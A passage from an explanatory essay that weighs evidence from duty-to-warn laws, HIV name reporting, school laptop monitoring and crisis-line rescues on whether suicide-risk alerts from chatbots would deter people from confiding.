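Adults are also an awkward comparison group for the indirect effect. Many patients who threaten other people are adults, as Poddar was, and the duty gives them their own reason to fear being reported. The argument in Edwards's homicide study depends on the laws driving some would-be killers away from effective treatment. If many disturbed adults were avoiding treatment, some increase in adult suicides would not be surprising, though it might be too small to detect.

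The bigger difficulty is that the laws concern harm to others. A later California ruling, Bellah v. Greenson, held that the Tarasoff duty does not cover patients who threaten only themselves. Therapists could also warn a suicidal teenager's parents before these laws existed. The laws could therefore have raised teenage suicides only by changing how therapists treated suicidal patients or what teenagers believed about therapists.

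Some evidence supports the first of these. Rosenhan and colleagues surveyed California therapists in 1987, and 15% of those who answered the question wrongly believed that the Tarasoff duty covered suicide, including 23% of psychologists and 6% of psychiatrists. Fear of liability under Tarasoff made up 14% of the reasons therapists gave for telling a suicidal patient's family, though concern for the patient was far more common. Some laws that leave the decision to therapists do mention harm to the patient, such as Connecticut's, which covers the risk of injury "to the person or to other individuals".

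It is less clear that teenagers would have known. Only 22% of the Californian therapists always discussed the possibility of a confidentiality breach with patients, and only 10% said they raised it with patients they considered suicidal. Teenagers who had never seen a therapist couldn't have learned about the law this way at all. Even therapists are often wrong about the law. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites research by Pabian and colleagues (2009) in which 76% of psychologists were misinformed about their own state's law. Many thought they had to warn when they didn't, or that warning was their only legal option.

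This confusion weakens the comparison between states. If therapists act as if Tarasoff applies to them even where no such law exists, practice will differ less between states than the laws do, and reporting could have a larger effect than Edwards found. But the confusion also makes it harder to believe that the wording or date of a state's law changed patients' behaviour quickly enough to affect yearly death counts.

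Researchers also disagree about which states have which law. Johnson and colleagues note that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while Herbert and colleagues counted 27. Edwards included states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts had only said they were ready to impose such a duty.

One weakness of the method is that it makes chance differences look significant if a state's yearly death rates are treated as unrelated. The rate in one year is a good guide to the rate in the next, so 23 yearly figures from one state contain much less information than 23 unrelated ones. Edwards corrected for this in the homicide study by allowing a state's errors to be correlated over time.

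Economists have since paid more attention to another problem with this method, which can make it understate a real effect or even reverse its sign. Once many states have a law, the method partly compares states that have just adopted one with states that did so years earlier. If the effects of the earlier laws are still growing, the newer states' increases look small by comparison. This could apply here, because about half the states had acted by 1986, and the estimated effect of homicide statutes grew from about 6% in their first two years to about 11% later. Sharma (2022) used newer techniques that allow for varying effects to study a different group of state mental health laws. Nobody seems to have applied those techniques to duty-to-warn laws.

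Nobody seems to have replicated either of Edwards's studies independently. The nearest related work, *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018), shares an author and examines when doctors are liable for a patient's suicide. About half of American states keep an old rule that doctors are not liable. The paper's results suggest that making psychiatrists liable may have an adverse effect, but this could be because psychiatrists who fear a lawsuit avoid suicidal patients, rather than because patients avoid psychiatrists. The 9% figure is therefore a reason to take avoidance seriously, particularly among teenagers, but a poor basis for estimating how many chatbot users alerts would drive away.

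### What therapists noticed

The psychiatrist Alan Stone argued in 1976 that the duty to protect would destroy patients' trust, but by 1984 he acknowledged that it had done less harm than he and others had feared (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010, *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*). The paper also found that courts seldom held clinicians liable, with only six of 70 appeal cases between 1985 and 2006 ending in a verdict against them.

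Rosenhan and colleagues received answers from 872 of the roughly 1,800 Californian therapists they reached. About 60% of those who answered the question said patients became at least somewhat more reluctant to reveal certain information once they knew the therapist might discuss their case with someone else. But 72% did not think any patient had ever left therapy for this reason. If therapists are right, patients who learn about the limits of confidentiality mostly stay in therapy but say less, which is consistent with the experiments on disclosure.

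Rosenhan and colleagues suggested that patients might be more likely to leave if they heard about the limits of confidentiality at the start, before they trusted the therapist. Their figures don't really support this. Among therapists who felt they had lost patients, 26% raised the subject at the start and 50% when a patient threatened violence. Among all therapists, the shares were 27% and 51%. Therapists who told patients early seem to have been no more likely to lose them than those who told them late.

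Therapists' reports are imperfect evidence, however. Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm, since the ruling made them liable. They also couldn't count people who never called. And 46% of the therapists said they avoided treating potentially dangerous patients, and two in five of those who gave reasons cited fear of Tarasoff liability. Some people therefore went without a therapist because therapists avoided them. Something similar could happen to chatbot users if a company that feared blame for a missed alert made its chatbot change the subject whenever suicide came up. Those users would be unable to discuss suicide with the chatbot even if they had no objection to alerts.

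### Care that people went without

Surveys of the general public can reach people who never sought care. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of home interviews from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, in which about a quarter of American middle-school and high-school students either recalled no routine check-up in the past two years or said they had gone without care they thought they needed. Among 1,123 boys in the analysis, those who gave worries about confidentiality as a reason for not seeking care were more likely than the others to have severe depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts, after adjustment for age, race, parents' education and insurance.

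This is some of the best evidence that the people who avoid help are the ones alerts are meant to reach. It doesn't show that confidentiality rules caused any of the boys' distress, or that a guarantee of secrecy would have brought them to a doctor. Suicidal boys may distrust adults generally, and a boy who didn't want to go may have picked confidentiality from a list of reasons because it sounded reasonable. The question also covered all kinds of health care, so a boy might have been hiding drug use or a sexual infection rather than suicidal thoughts.

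Survey research hints that the average person is not much deterred. Rosenhan and colleagues cite a study by Eleanor Singer (1978) in which assurances of confidentiality had a small but significant effect on whether people agreed to answer a social survey. But answering one carries little risk for most people, so the suicidal boys are a better guide to who stays away when the risk is larger.

### Named HIV reporting

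HIV reporting is one of the few cases in which researchers measured both people's fears and their later behaviour. During the 1980s and 1990s, some American states began requiring the names of people who tested positive for HIV to be sent to the state health department. Critics expected people to stop getting tested. In its comments on draft federal guidelines, the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, cited a survey in which 72% of respondents said they would get tested if the state identified them by a code, and 61% if it used their names. That is a relative fall of 15%, close to the 14% fall that Ford and colleagues found in pupils' willingness to return to a doctor who mentioned limits to confidentiality.

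Actual testing did not fall in the same way. Allyn Nakashima and colleagues compared the number of tests at publicly funded sites in six states in the year before and the year after named reporting began. According to California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS*, the total rose in four of the six. Dennis Osmond and colleagues studied services in eight states and found no effect of named reporting. UCSF's *New study finds no clear evidence benefits ongoing debate about name reporting* (1999) quotes Osmond as saying the data showed both its feared harms and its promised benefits "to be exaggerated".

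The benefits Osmond meant were faster contact with infected people's partners and better access to health care. Supporters had expected reporting to improve both, so this evidence counts against confident predictions on either side. Chatbot alerts could likewise drive some people away while doing little for those who stay.

Ignorance of the rules may explain much of the gap between fear and behaviour, since a policy can't deter someone who has never heard of it. Researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, found that most respondents did not know their state's reporting policy. People more often put off testing because they were afraid of learning that they were infected, or thought they were unlikely to have been exposed, than because of reporting. Alerts from ChatGPT or Instagram may be much better known, because the companies announce them, newspapers cover them and users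 find them in their settings.

People who did know about named reporting could often avoid it. Relias Media's *Impact of name-based HIV reporting is 'exaggerated,' suggests new study* notes that four of the five places with named reporting in Osmond and colleagues' study also offered anonymous testing, so those who most feared having their names recorded could still get a test. Adults who use ChatGPT can similarly avoid Trusted Contact, but users of Chinese companion chatbots have no such option.

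The HIV results may also understate the effect of a chatbot alert. Being reported to a health department that keeps a confidential list is less frightening than having a parent or close friend alerted. And because a positive test leads to treatment, people had a strong reason to get tested even if they disliked the rule. Someone confiding in a chatbot may expect to gain much less.

The totals hid differences between groups. Testing by gay men fell in Louisiana and Tennessee, and testing by people who injected drugs fell in Louisiana, Michigan and New Jersey. Nakashima and colleagues still judged the overall impact small. The ACLU also cited a survey in which people who tested positive in states with named reporting had an average count of 225 CD4 cells, immune cells that decline as HIV advances, compared with 304 elsewhere. The lower figure suggests that people in those states got tested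 later. The states may have differed in other ways, but test totals can't show whether people got tested late.

The CDC also concluded that named reporting might lead some people to delay or avoid testing, particularly men who have sex with men. Another CDC report found that they were the group that most often chose anonymous testing, which was associated with getting medical care earlier in the disease.

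A chatbot company could repeat this mistake by counting all its users. Most ChatGPT users never write about suicide, so the total could keep growing while the few who had meant to confide suicidal thoughts stayed away. To get a useful count, the company would have to count conversations about suicide, separately for teenagers and adults.

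## What schools show about telling parents and monitoring pupils

Teenagers were the most likely to hold back when others were watching, and many American teenagers already face something like a chatbot alert at school. A pupil who tells a school counsellor about suicidal thoughts can expect the counsellor to tell a parent. Software may also scan what the pupil types on a school laptop and alert staff to signs of suicide risk. This software is the closest existing match to the alerts chatbot companies send to parents, and schools have used it long enough for pupils to learn about it and react.

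### When a school counsellor tells a parent

American school counsellors promise pupils confidentiality, but under the ethical standards of the American School Counselor Association they should tell parents or the authorities when a pupil poses a serious and foreseeable risk of harm to themselves or others. Nor should they dismiss the danger when they talk to parents, even if an assessment finds a low risk. The reason given in the standards is that pupils may understate their risk to keep parents from finding out.

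The law varies by state. In Maryland, friends of 13-year-old Nicole Eisel told school counsellors that she intended to kill herself. The counsellors asked her about it, she denied it, and they did not tell her parents. After her death, the state's highest court held in Eisel v. Board of Education (1991) that counsellors who know of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. Counsellors in Maryland may therefore have to tell a parent even when the pupil denies being suicidal.

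A counsellor will usually make the call whether or not the pupil agrees, but can still ask the pupil to agree to it or to make it together. The teenagers in Fox and colleagues' survey reported much less harm from breaches of confidentiality handled this way.

### What pupils say about confidentiality

Cheng, Savageau and colleagues surveyed 1,295 pupils at three high schools in Massachusetts for *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), and 68% had concerns about the privacy of a school health centre. A quarter said they would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out. More pupils had health concerns they wanted to hide from friends and classmates (69%) than from parents (58%), so alerting a friend instead of a parent would not suit everyone.

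In one survey, 86% of pupils with a regular source of care said they would go to their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% said they would go there with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs. The survey is more than 30 years old, asked what pupils would do and did not ask specifically about suicidal thoughts, so it is better evidence that pupils want privacy than of how many suicidal pupils stay silent.

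A much larger recent study, *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* (Soneson, Fazel and colleagues, 2025), analysed a 2023 survey of 17,729 secondary school pupils. The survey listed five concerns about privacy, confidentiality and the use of data, and asked whether any of them had affected the answers pupils had just given. Of the pupils, 46% had at least one concern. Of those, 29% said that a concern had made their answers less accurate, which is 13% of all the pupils.

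Those pupils were also more likely to leave sensitive questions blank. Their odds of doing so were 1.5 to 3.4 times those of other pupils on measures of depression and anxiety, disordered eating, and maltreatment. The odds of reporting a concern were about two and a half times as high for girls as for boys, and nearly six times as high for gender-diverse pupils as for boys. The groups differed less in how often they admitted answering inaccurately.

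The 13% is hard to convert into an estimate of suppression. Pupils with nothing to hide had no reason to alter their answers, so the share among pupils with serious problems may be higher. Some pupils may also have exaggerated their problems, and some who lied may not have admitted it. The pupils were also answering a research survey, not talking to a counsellor who might call their parents. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* covers a setting closer to a chatbot alert, a digital tool for spotting suicide risk in high schools, and reports that both pupils and staff wanted more attention to confidentiality.

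### How the software flags a pupil

Monitoring is now routine in American schools. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, in which 89% of teachers and 87% of pupils said their school monitored what pupils do online. Only half of parents said the same.

One of the largest providers is Gaggle, which about 1,500 school districts use to monitor some six million pupils. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, describe how it works:

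1. An algorithm scans what a pupil searches for or writes on a school laptop at any hour, or on a personal device while the pupil is logged into a school account.
2. If it detects possible signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to reviewers at Gaggle.
3. If the reviewers think the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. It phones if the danger seems imminent, and in rare cases it asks the police to check on the pupil because nobody at the school has answered.
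4. School staff decide what to do. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said that the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases.

UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* describes an analysis of the companies' websites, in which 71% of companies reported using AI to flag activity but only 43% reported using human review teams. About 29% gave pupils risk scores.

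The first three steps closely resemble what OpenAI and Meta do, but Gaggle's alert goes to school staff, who can decide whether to involve a parent. The Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* describes a school employee who gets alerts from another product, GoGuardian Beacon, and chooses whether to meet the pupil or call home. That choice matters when a pupil's home life is part of the problem. In The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, reprinted from the news site The Beacon, a technology director in New Franklin, Missouri, doubted whether parents should see every alert, because "sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue". When a chatbot company alerts a parent directly, no counsellor first decides whether the parent should be told.

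A few schools use chatbots that alert staff. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes one that scans everything pupils write to it. If it detects a possible risk, it tells the pupil that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. A pupil who says yes chooses what is happening from a short list. If the problem is severe, the chatbot asks standard questions about its severity, refers the pupil to a crisis line and helps the pupil write a safety plan. School staff also receive an automated email and text message. If the pupil says no, one of the company's clinicians reviews the chat within 24 hours.

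This procedure lets the pupil correct a mistake before staff hear about it, which could prevent many false alerts. A pupil who fears the consequences can also easily deny the risk, though the clinician's review provides some protection. The published study compared pupils before and after they used the program, so it can't show whether the alerts made anyone say less. That would require a comparison with pupils who used the same chatbot without alerts.

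### How many alerts are false

Schools rarely publish how many alerts are false, and the companies keep their figures private. Most of what is known comes from reporters who requested records or watched board meetings. The Associated Press analysed data from Lawrence, Kansas, and collected figures from Polk County, Florida, for Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025). Bryan and Lurye gathered figures for Vancouver and for Owasso, Oklahoma. The news site The 74 obtained Gaggle's reports from Minneapolis, and IAPP's *Student monitoring program raises surveillance questions* (2021) summarises them.

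| District | Period | Alerts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Staff judged almost two thirds to be non-issues |
| Polk County | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |
| Vancouver | 12 months | Alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils | They made up about 10% of all pupils |
| Owasso | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 were for suicide |
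| Minneapolis | 6 months | 1,300 incident reports | A quarter of the incidents took place in school hours |

More than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence came from homework. Staff there summoned a photography class over suspected nudity, but the pupils' photos contained none. Gaggle also flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that included the words "mental health". At another school, a pupil's search for song lyrics triggered a Beacon alert. One class assignment at a Missouri school produced 26 alerts, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024).

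The Lawrence figure covers nudity, violence and bullying as well as suicide, so the share of false alerts about suicide could be lower or higher than two thirds. Staff also made these judgements at the time, and a pupil they cleared may still have been in danger. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out in Time in 2024 that no study had followed up flagged pupils to count true and false alerts.

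Even harmless false alerts mean that each useful alert has to do more good to make up for the users who stop confiding. In the earlier invented example, each alert had to do 2.6 times as much good as each silence did harm. If two thirds of the alerts are useless, each of the others has to do about eight times as much good as each silence does harm. If false alerts also frighten people or start arguments at home, the useful ones have to do even more good.

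Staff in some districts think even false alerts can be useful. A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have met. But that depends on having counsellors with enough time, and Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost about as much as one extra counsellor. New Franklin has about 400 pupils, and its free program, Bark, has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022. That is at least 500 per pupil, too many for any school to follow each one with a meeting.

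### Pupils who got help

Alerts have led adults to pupils in serious danger. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes a 16-year-old in Neosho, Missouri, who wrote to a friend at night that she planned to kill herself. Beacon, the monitoring software, alerted the head counsellor, who told the police. An officer woke the girl's mother, who hadn't known about the software. They found that the girl had already begun an attempt and rushed her to hospital.

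Tracy Clements, then Neosho's director of counselling, had thought the software was a distraction from real work. Within weeks of the trial beginning, there was an alert about a pupil whose parents she couldn't reach, so she drove to the pupil's home and found signs that the pupil was preparing an attempt. In the article that The Pitch reprinted, she said that alerts also identified sociable, successful pupils who hid their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google". Some people confide in chatbots for the same reason, and in Neosho that honesty helped adults notice pupils in distress.

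Officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. K-12 Dive reported that staff interviewed by RAND also described cases that monitoring had caught, although parents, advocates and some staff worried about accuracy and privacy. According to research reviewed in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring for risk of harm, while pupils' views are mixed. One Vancouver parent was upset that the district had accidentally released pupils' private writing to reporters, but said she would also like to avoid a school shooting or a suicide. Parents have reason to value alerts, since a third of those in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* first learned of a possible risk from the app they had bought.

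These accounts are stronger evidence than the companies' totals. Gaggle said that it had saved 1,408 lives in one year. According to Education Week (2021), it based the number on reports from school districts, flagged content that contained a clear plan for suicide, or both. Some of those pupils would have survived without an alert, since most people who plan a suicide do not die by it. GoGuardian (2025) announced that Beacon had prevented an estimated 18,623 pupils from coming to physical harm, but according to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk pupils it had notified schools about. The total can therefore include pupils whose alerts were triggered by a poem or song lyric.

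Reporters at The Dallas Morning News examined more than 4,200 social media posts that a service called Social Sentinel had flagged to four colleges, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. None seemed to contain an imminent, serious threat of violence or self-harm, and no college could name a student whose life the service had saved. However, Social Sentinel scanned public posts, where students may reveal less than in searches and messages.

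### Pupils who change what they write

Many pupils say they censor themselves. In a 2021 survey reported in THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021), 60% of pupils said they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew someone was monitoring them. In CDT's survey the following year, about half agreed with a similar statement, and about 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for (Education Week, 2022).

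These percentages don't show what share of suicidal pupils would stay silent. "True thoughts" could include a low opinion of a teacher, and being careful about searches might mean avoiding games in class. The question also supplied the reason for holding back, so pupils who would have kept their thoughts to themselves anyway could easily agree. CDT campaigns on privacy, which is a reason to read its interpretation cautiously, though it is unsurprising that pupils dislike being watched.

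Some pupils became cautious about what they wrote or searched for. Pupils in Lawrence asked one another "Will this get Gaggled?" before sending emails or finishing presentations, according to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database. When Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, learned about the monitoring software, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. She had done nothing wrong and was in no danger, but she didn't want staff to ask her about it. Similarly, participants in Knorr and Ammerman's phone study objected most often to being contacted at all.

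The counsellor in Vancouver considered Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm risk, but added that pupils find a way round it once they know it has flagged them. Many use their phones instead. Pupils whose only computer belongs to the school have less choice, so monitoring may silence poorer pupils more completely than those who can confide elsewhere on their own devices.

Yet pupils keep writing about suicide on monitored accounts. Owasso, which had used Gaggle since 2016, received 281 alerts for suicide in the 2023–24 school year. Some pupils and parents there had learned of the software late, but nearly nine in ten pupils nationally say their school monitors them. Pupils may forget about the monitoring, doubt that anyone will read a particular document, or need to write even without privacy. The alerts are evidence against the view that known monitoring silences almost everybody,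 but they don't show how many more there would have been if pupils had felt unobserved.

A few pupils even write things because they know someone will read them. In a district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that one of them would see the words. The former superintendent called this the pupil's way of asking for help.

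The damage to trust can be worse when an adult has promised confidentiality. A teacher in Durham, North Carolina, promised it to pupils for an assignment on mental health, not knowing that the district was testing Gaggle, a monitoring program. The software then alerted school officials to something private that a pupil had written. An advocate also told the school board that an alert about self-harm had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. Surveys had found that most staff thought Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

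### Police visits at night

Three quarters of the Minneapolis incidents took place outside school hours, when counsellors are at home. Some schools therefore rely on the police. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 37% of teachers at schools that monitor pupils out of hours said the police received out-of-hours alerts directly, and 44% of teachers reported police contact with pupils as a result of monitoring. This contact may have concerned threats to others as well as suicide.

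Such an arrangement led to the rescue in Neosho, and also to a visit that a Connecticut family described to The New York Times. Three officers came to their door around midnight and questioned their 17-year-old daughter about something on her school laptop, which turned out to be from a poem she had written years before. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of the girl's life.

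In Polk County, staff received nearly 500 alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told the Associated Press that many children remember these compulsory assessments as traumatic and damaging. The records don't show in how many of the 72 cases the pupil would otherwise have attempted suicide, but they do show that a pupil's fear of hospital can be realistic. Knorr and Ammerman's participants feared police visits that never came, but a pupil in Polk County who typed the same words might well have met a police officer.

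### Whether suicides fell

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers pupils' suicide rates, and in 2023 RAND had found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Researchers have used alerts to study pupils' behaviour without testing the effects of the alerts. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, for instance, used data from Bark to compare the online activity of pupils who later showed suicidal behaviour with that of other pupils, but it did not compare monitored schools with unmonitored ones.

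One study did use a comparison group. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compared youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 other counties, using the same method that Edwards applied to duty-to-warn laws. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for population characteristics and region.

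If Beacon caused this difference, it would be important evidence on the risk of silencing pupils. A county's suicide rate reflects both the lives that alerts saved and any lost because monitoring stopped pupils from confiding, so a fall would mean that the good outweighed the harm. Hardly any other evidence on alerts measures both effects at once.

However, there are reasons to doubt that Beacon caused so large a fall. School districts chose to use it, and districts that buy suicide-detection software may also hire counsellors or run prevention campaigns. Counting only sustained users leaves out places that stopped using it, perhaps because the alerts were not helping. The pandemic came in the middle of the period and affected counties differently, and the researchers had only two years of data from before it to check that the groups were alike.

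The effect is also surprisingly large. If Beacon covered half of the young people in an average Beacon county, the suicide rate among them would have had to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. An alert can prevent a suicide only if the pupil types something revealing on a school account and staff then reach them in time, which is unlikely to happen in half of all youth suicides. The researchers cautioned that they could draw only limited causal inferences. GoGuardian acknowledged this in a post about the study, but its later press release listed the 26.4% figure as part of a "proven track record of helping save lives".

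Neosho's own record is striking but has similar problems. The district averaged two pupil suicides a year before it adopted Beacon, then had none for four years. If the risk had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a death would be about 1 in 3,000. Something probably changed, but the earlier deaths may have been a cluster that would have ended anyway, and districts often buy such software just after their worst years. Clements also credited earlier community work that had taught pupils how to cope and where to find help.

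### How far schools resemble chatbots

A pupil's school account belongs to the school, and Gaggle's chief executive argues that it isn't the place for unlimited self-exploration. Few pupils have a real choice about the monitoring. Neosho included consent to it in the form that parents sign for a laptop, and Owasso refused when Zoe Reiland's father asked if she could bring her own computer instead. District Administration reports that RAND found schools enrol pupils automatically and leave it to families to opt out, so some pupils can leave in principle. By contrast, adults choose whether to turn on ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, and a teenager's account is linked to a parent's only if the teenager agrees.

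Pupils flagged by school software were also usually writing to a friend, searching the web or doing homework, not confiding in the school. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has chosen to confide in it, and may feel more betrayed if the company behind it alerts someone else. That user can also switch to another chatbot in seconds, while a pupil has to keep the school account for classwork. School monitoring therefore probably loses fewer users than chatbot alerts would, and the self-censorship that pupils report may understate how readily chatbot users would switch.

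School monitoring and chatbot alerts now overlap. GoGuardian announced in 2025 that Beacon would also scan pupils' conversations with AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini for signs of self-harm. A teenager who has never linked a ChatGPT account to a parent's may still set off an alert by using ChatGPT on a school laptop, and the school may then call the parents. If that teenager later stops writing to ChatGPT about suicide, OpenAI's records would show the change but no OpenAI alert that could explain it.

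## What crisis lines show about sending help without consent

Crisis lines are the human service most like a chatbot. Callers talk to a stranger from a distance, often at night and anonymously, and the stranger may conclude that a caller is in danger but doesn't want anyone told. In an *active rescue*, a crisis line sends emergency services to a caller, sometimes without the caller's consent. Some lines require this in the gravest cases, and others do it only if the caller asks. Critics of active rescue argue, much as critics of chatbot alerts do, that people who fear a rescue will hide how suicidal they are or not call at all.

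### When four crisis lines act without consent

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is an American network of more than 200 local centres that people can phone, text or message. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat. Counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts in the past few days and any self-harm that day. They judge a person to be at imminent risk if they believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts.

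The counsellor must then try to agree with the caller on the least invasive way to keep them safe, such as a safety plan, a relative who can stay with them, or a visit from a mobile team of mental health workers. If the caller can't or won't take part and remains at imminent risk, or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must ask for emergency services with or without the caller's consent. Ideally a supervisor approves the request beforehand, and a supervisor must review every such case afterwards. The centre must also try to confirm that the emergency services reached the person.

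*Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of...* (2024) gives three reasons for overriding a caller's wishes. Most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying until the end, and calling a suicide prevention service suggests that the caller is too. Suicidal distress also narrows thinking, so people stop seeing other ways to ease their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further. But the 988 Lifeline also concedes its critics' main premise, that contact with the police can be traumatic and dangerous and that an involuntary intervention can deter people from seeking help in future.

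Its December 2022 policy dropped the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that in practice it was "not that different" from the old one. The 2024 revision requires centres to look for local alternatives to the police and to train counsellors in the dangers of police visits, particularly for people of colour, disabled people and LGBTQ people, but it keeps the duty to act without consent as a last resort.

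Mishara and Weisstub's *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention* contrasts American helplines with Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer calls in the UK and Ireland. Samaritans respects a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, while American helplines must intervene during an attempt, even against the caller's will.

The contrast is less sharp in current practice. Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan* lists eight exceptions to confidentiality. One allows volunteers to call an ambulance for a caller who seems incapable of making rational decisions, for example because they don't understand the risks, can't remember their situation, or lose consciousness during the call. Samaritans may also act to protect a child or an "adult at risk". *Learn about our Safeguarding Policy* (Watts, 2023) defines the latter as an adult with care needs who can't protect themselves from abuse,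 so suicidal thoughts alone would not qualify. Nothing on the list clearly covers an adult who is thinking rationally and intends to die.

Samaritans can also act only if they know who the caller is. Their volunteers don't see phone numbers, and callers needn't give a name, so a caller who fears an ambulance can prevent one from being sent by withholding their details. In 2023–24, the year Samaritans revised their policies on confidentiality and self-determination, volunteers raised 3,790 concerns about callers' safety, and staff made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as ambulances and the police, according to the charity's *Our principles*. These figures include children in danger and threats to other people, so they don't show how often Samaritans acted for a suicidal adult.

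Childline, a British helpline for children, has a lower threshold. Under Childline's *Our confidentiality promise*, counsellors may tell someone if they believe a child's life is in danger, now or in the future. They may contact an ambulance, the police, social services or another professional. They can see the child's phone number or internet address and may pass it on. They try to talk to the child first about who would be best to tell and what might happen next. If they can't, they message the child by the next day to explain what they did. But Childline has told children that it will never tell a parent or carer what they said.

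Childline says it explains its rules openly because a child who knows them can choose when to speak and keep control of the situation. A child can also ask what a counsellor would have to pass on before saying it. Childline does not rely on callers being unaware of the rules, and it accepts that some children will hold back for a time.

Trans Lifeline, an American helpline staffed by trans people, has always refused to send emergency services unless the caller asks. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists two other exceptions, for credible threats to somebody else and for child abuse that the law requires it to report. Trans Lifeline argues that a rescue can add to the causes of a trans caller's distress. The police may be violent or abusive, the caller may lose their home because of a hospital bill, a psychiatric detention may count against them when they seek gender-affirming treatment,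 and a visit may reveal a young caller's identity to a hostile family. The helpline also says that many callers wouldn't talk to it, even about everyday matters, without the assurance that it won't call the authorities.

Samaritans NYC, which runs a hotline for the general public in New York, has the same policy. It doesn't use caller ID or trace calls, and it promises not to send the police or an ambulance without the caller's consent.

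### How often rescues happen

988's operators have long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve the emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the 988 network, explains where the figure comes from and collects the published research. The rate depends heavily on which calls are counted.

| Calls | Number | Emergency services sent | Sent without the caller's agreement |
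|---|---|---|---|
| All calls at the reporting centres, 2019–23 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | At least 0.8% |
| Callers at some risk of suicide (study published in 2007) | 1,085 | 13% | — |
| Callers at imminent risk, 2012 | 491 | 43% | 25% |
| Callers who had begun an attempt, 2012 | 99 | 77% | 47% |

The low figure for all calls includes people who phone because they are lonely, upset or worried about somebody else. It is accurate, but it would falsely reassure a caller with a definite plan, because counsellors sent emergency services to more than two in five callers whom they judged to be at imminent risk.

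The 2012 figures come from a study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues in which 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form about every caller at imminent risk. On 192 of the 491 calls (39%), the counsellor judged by the end that the risk had fallen enough to make a rescue unnecessary. Emergency services went out on 213 of the other 299 calls, with the caller's agreement on 94 and without it on 121 (a couple of calls fell into both groups). On most of the remaining calls, counsellors used less drastic measures. Some callers agreed to go to hospital, and in other cases the counsellor involved a third party without the caller's permission, which is the closest a crisis line comes to a chatbot company's alert.

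In about 58% of these cases, all of which counsellors had judged urgent, talking either eased the danger or led the caller to accept emergency help. But the counsellors were reporting on their own work, and may have overrated how far they calmed people or how freely callers agreed. A caller who agrees after hearing that the police will come anyway has not really consented. 988's current definition of a voluntary intervention excludes coercion, but it took effect ten years after Gould and colleagues collected their forms, so the 58% may include some callers who were coerced.

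Most of the rescues without agreement also rested on a prediction. In 47 of the 121, the caller had already begun an attempt, but in the other 74 the counsellor only expected one. Such predictions are unreliable. Drapeau quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who argued in 2006 that suicide risk changes from minute to minute, which makes any prediction of imminent suicide "illusory". The case for overriding the caller is strongest during an attempt, when the danger plainly exists, and it is weaker for at least some of the other 74.

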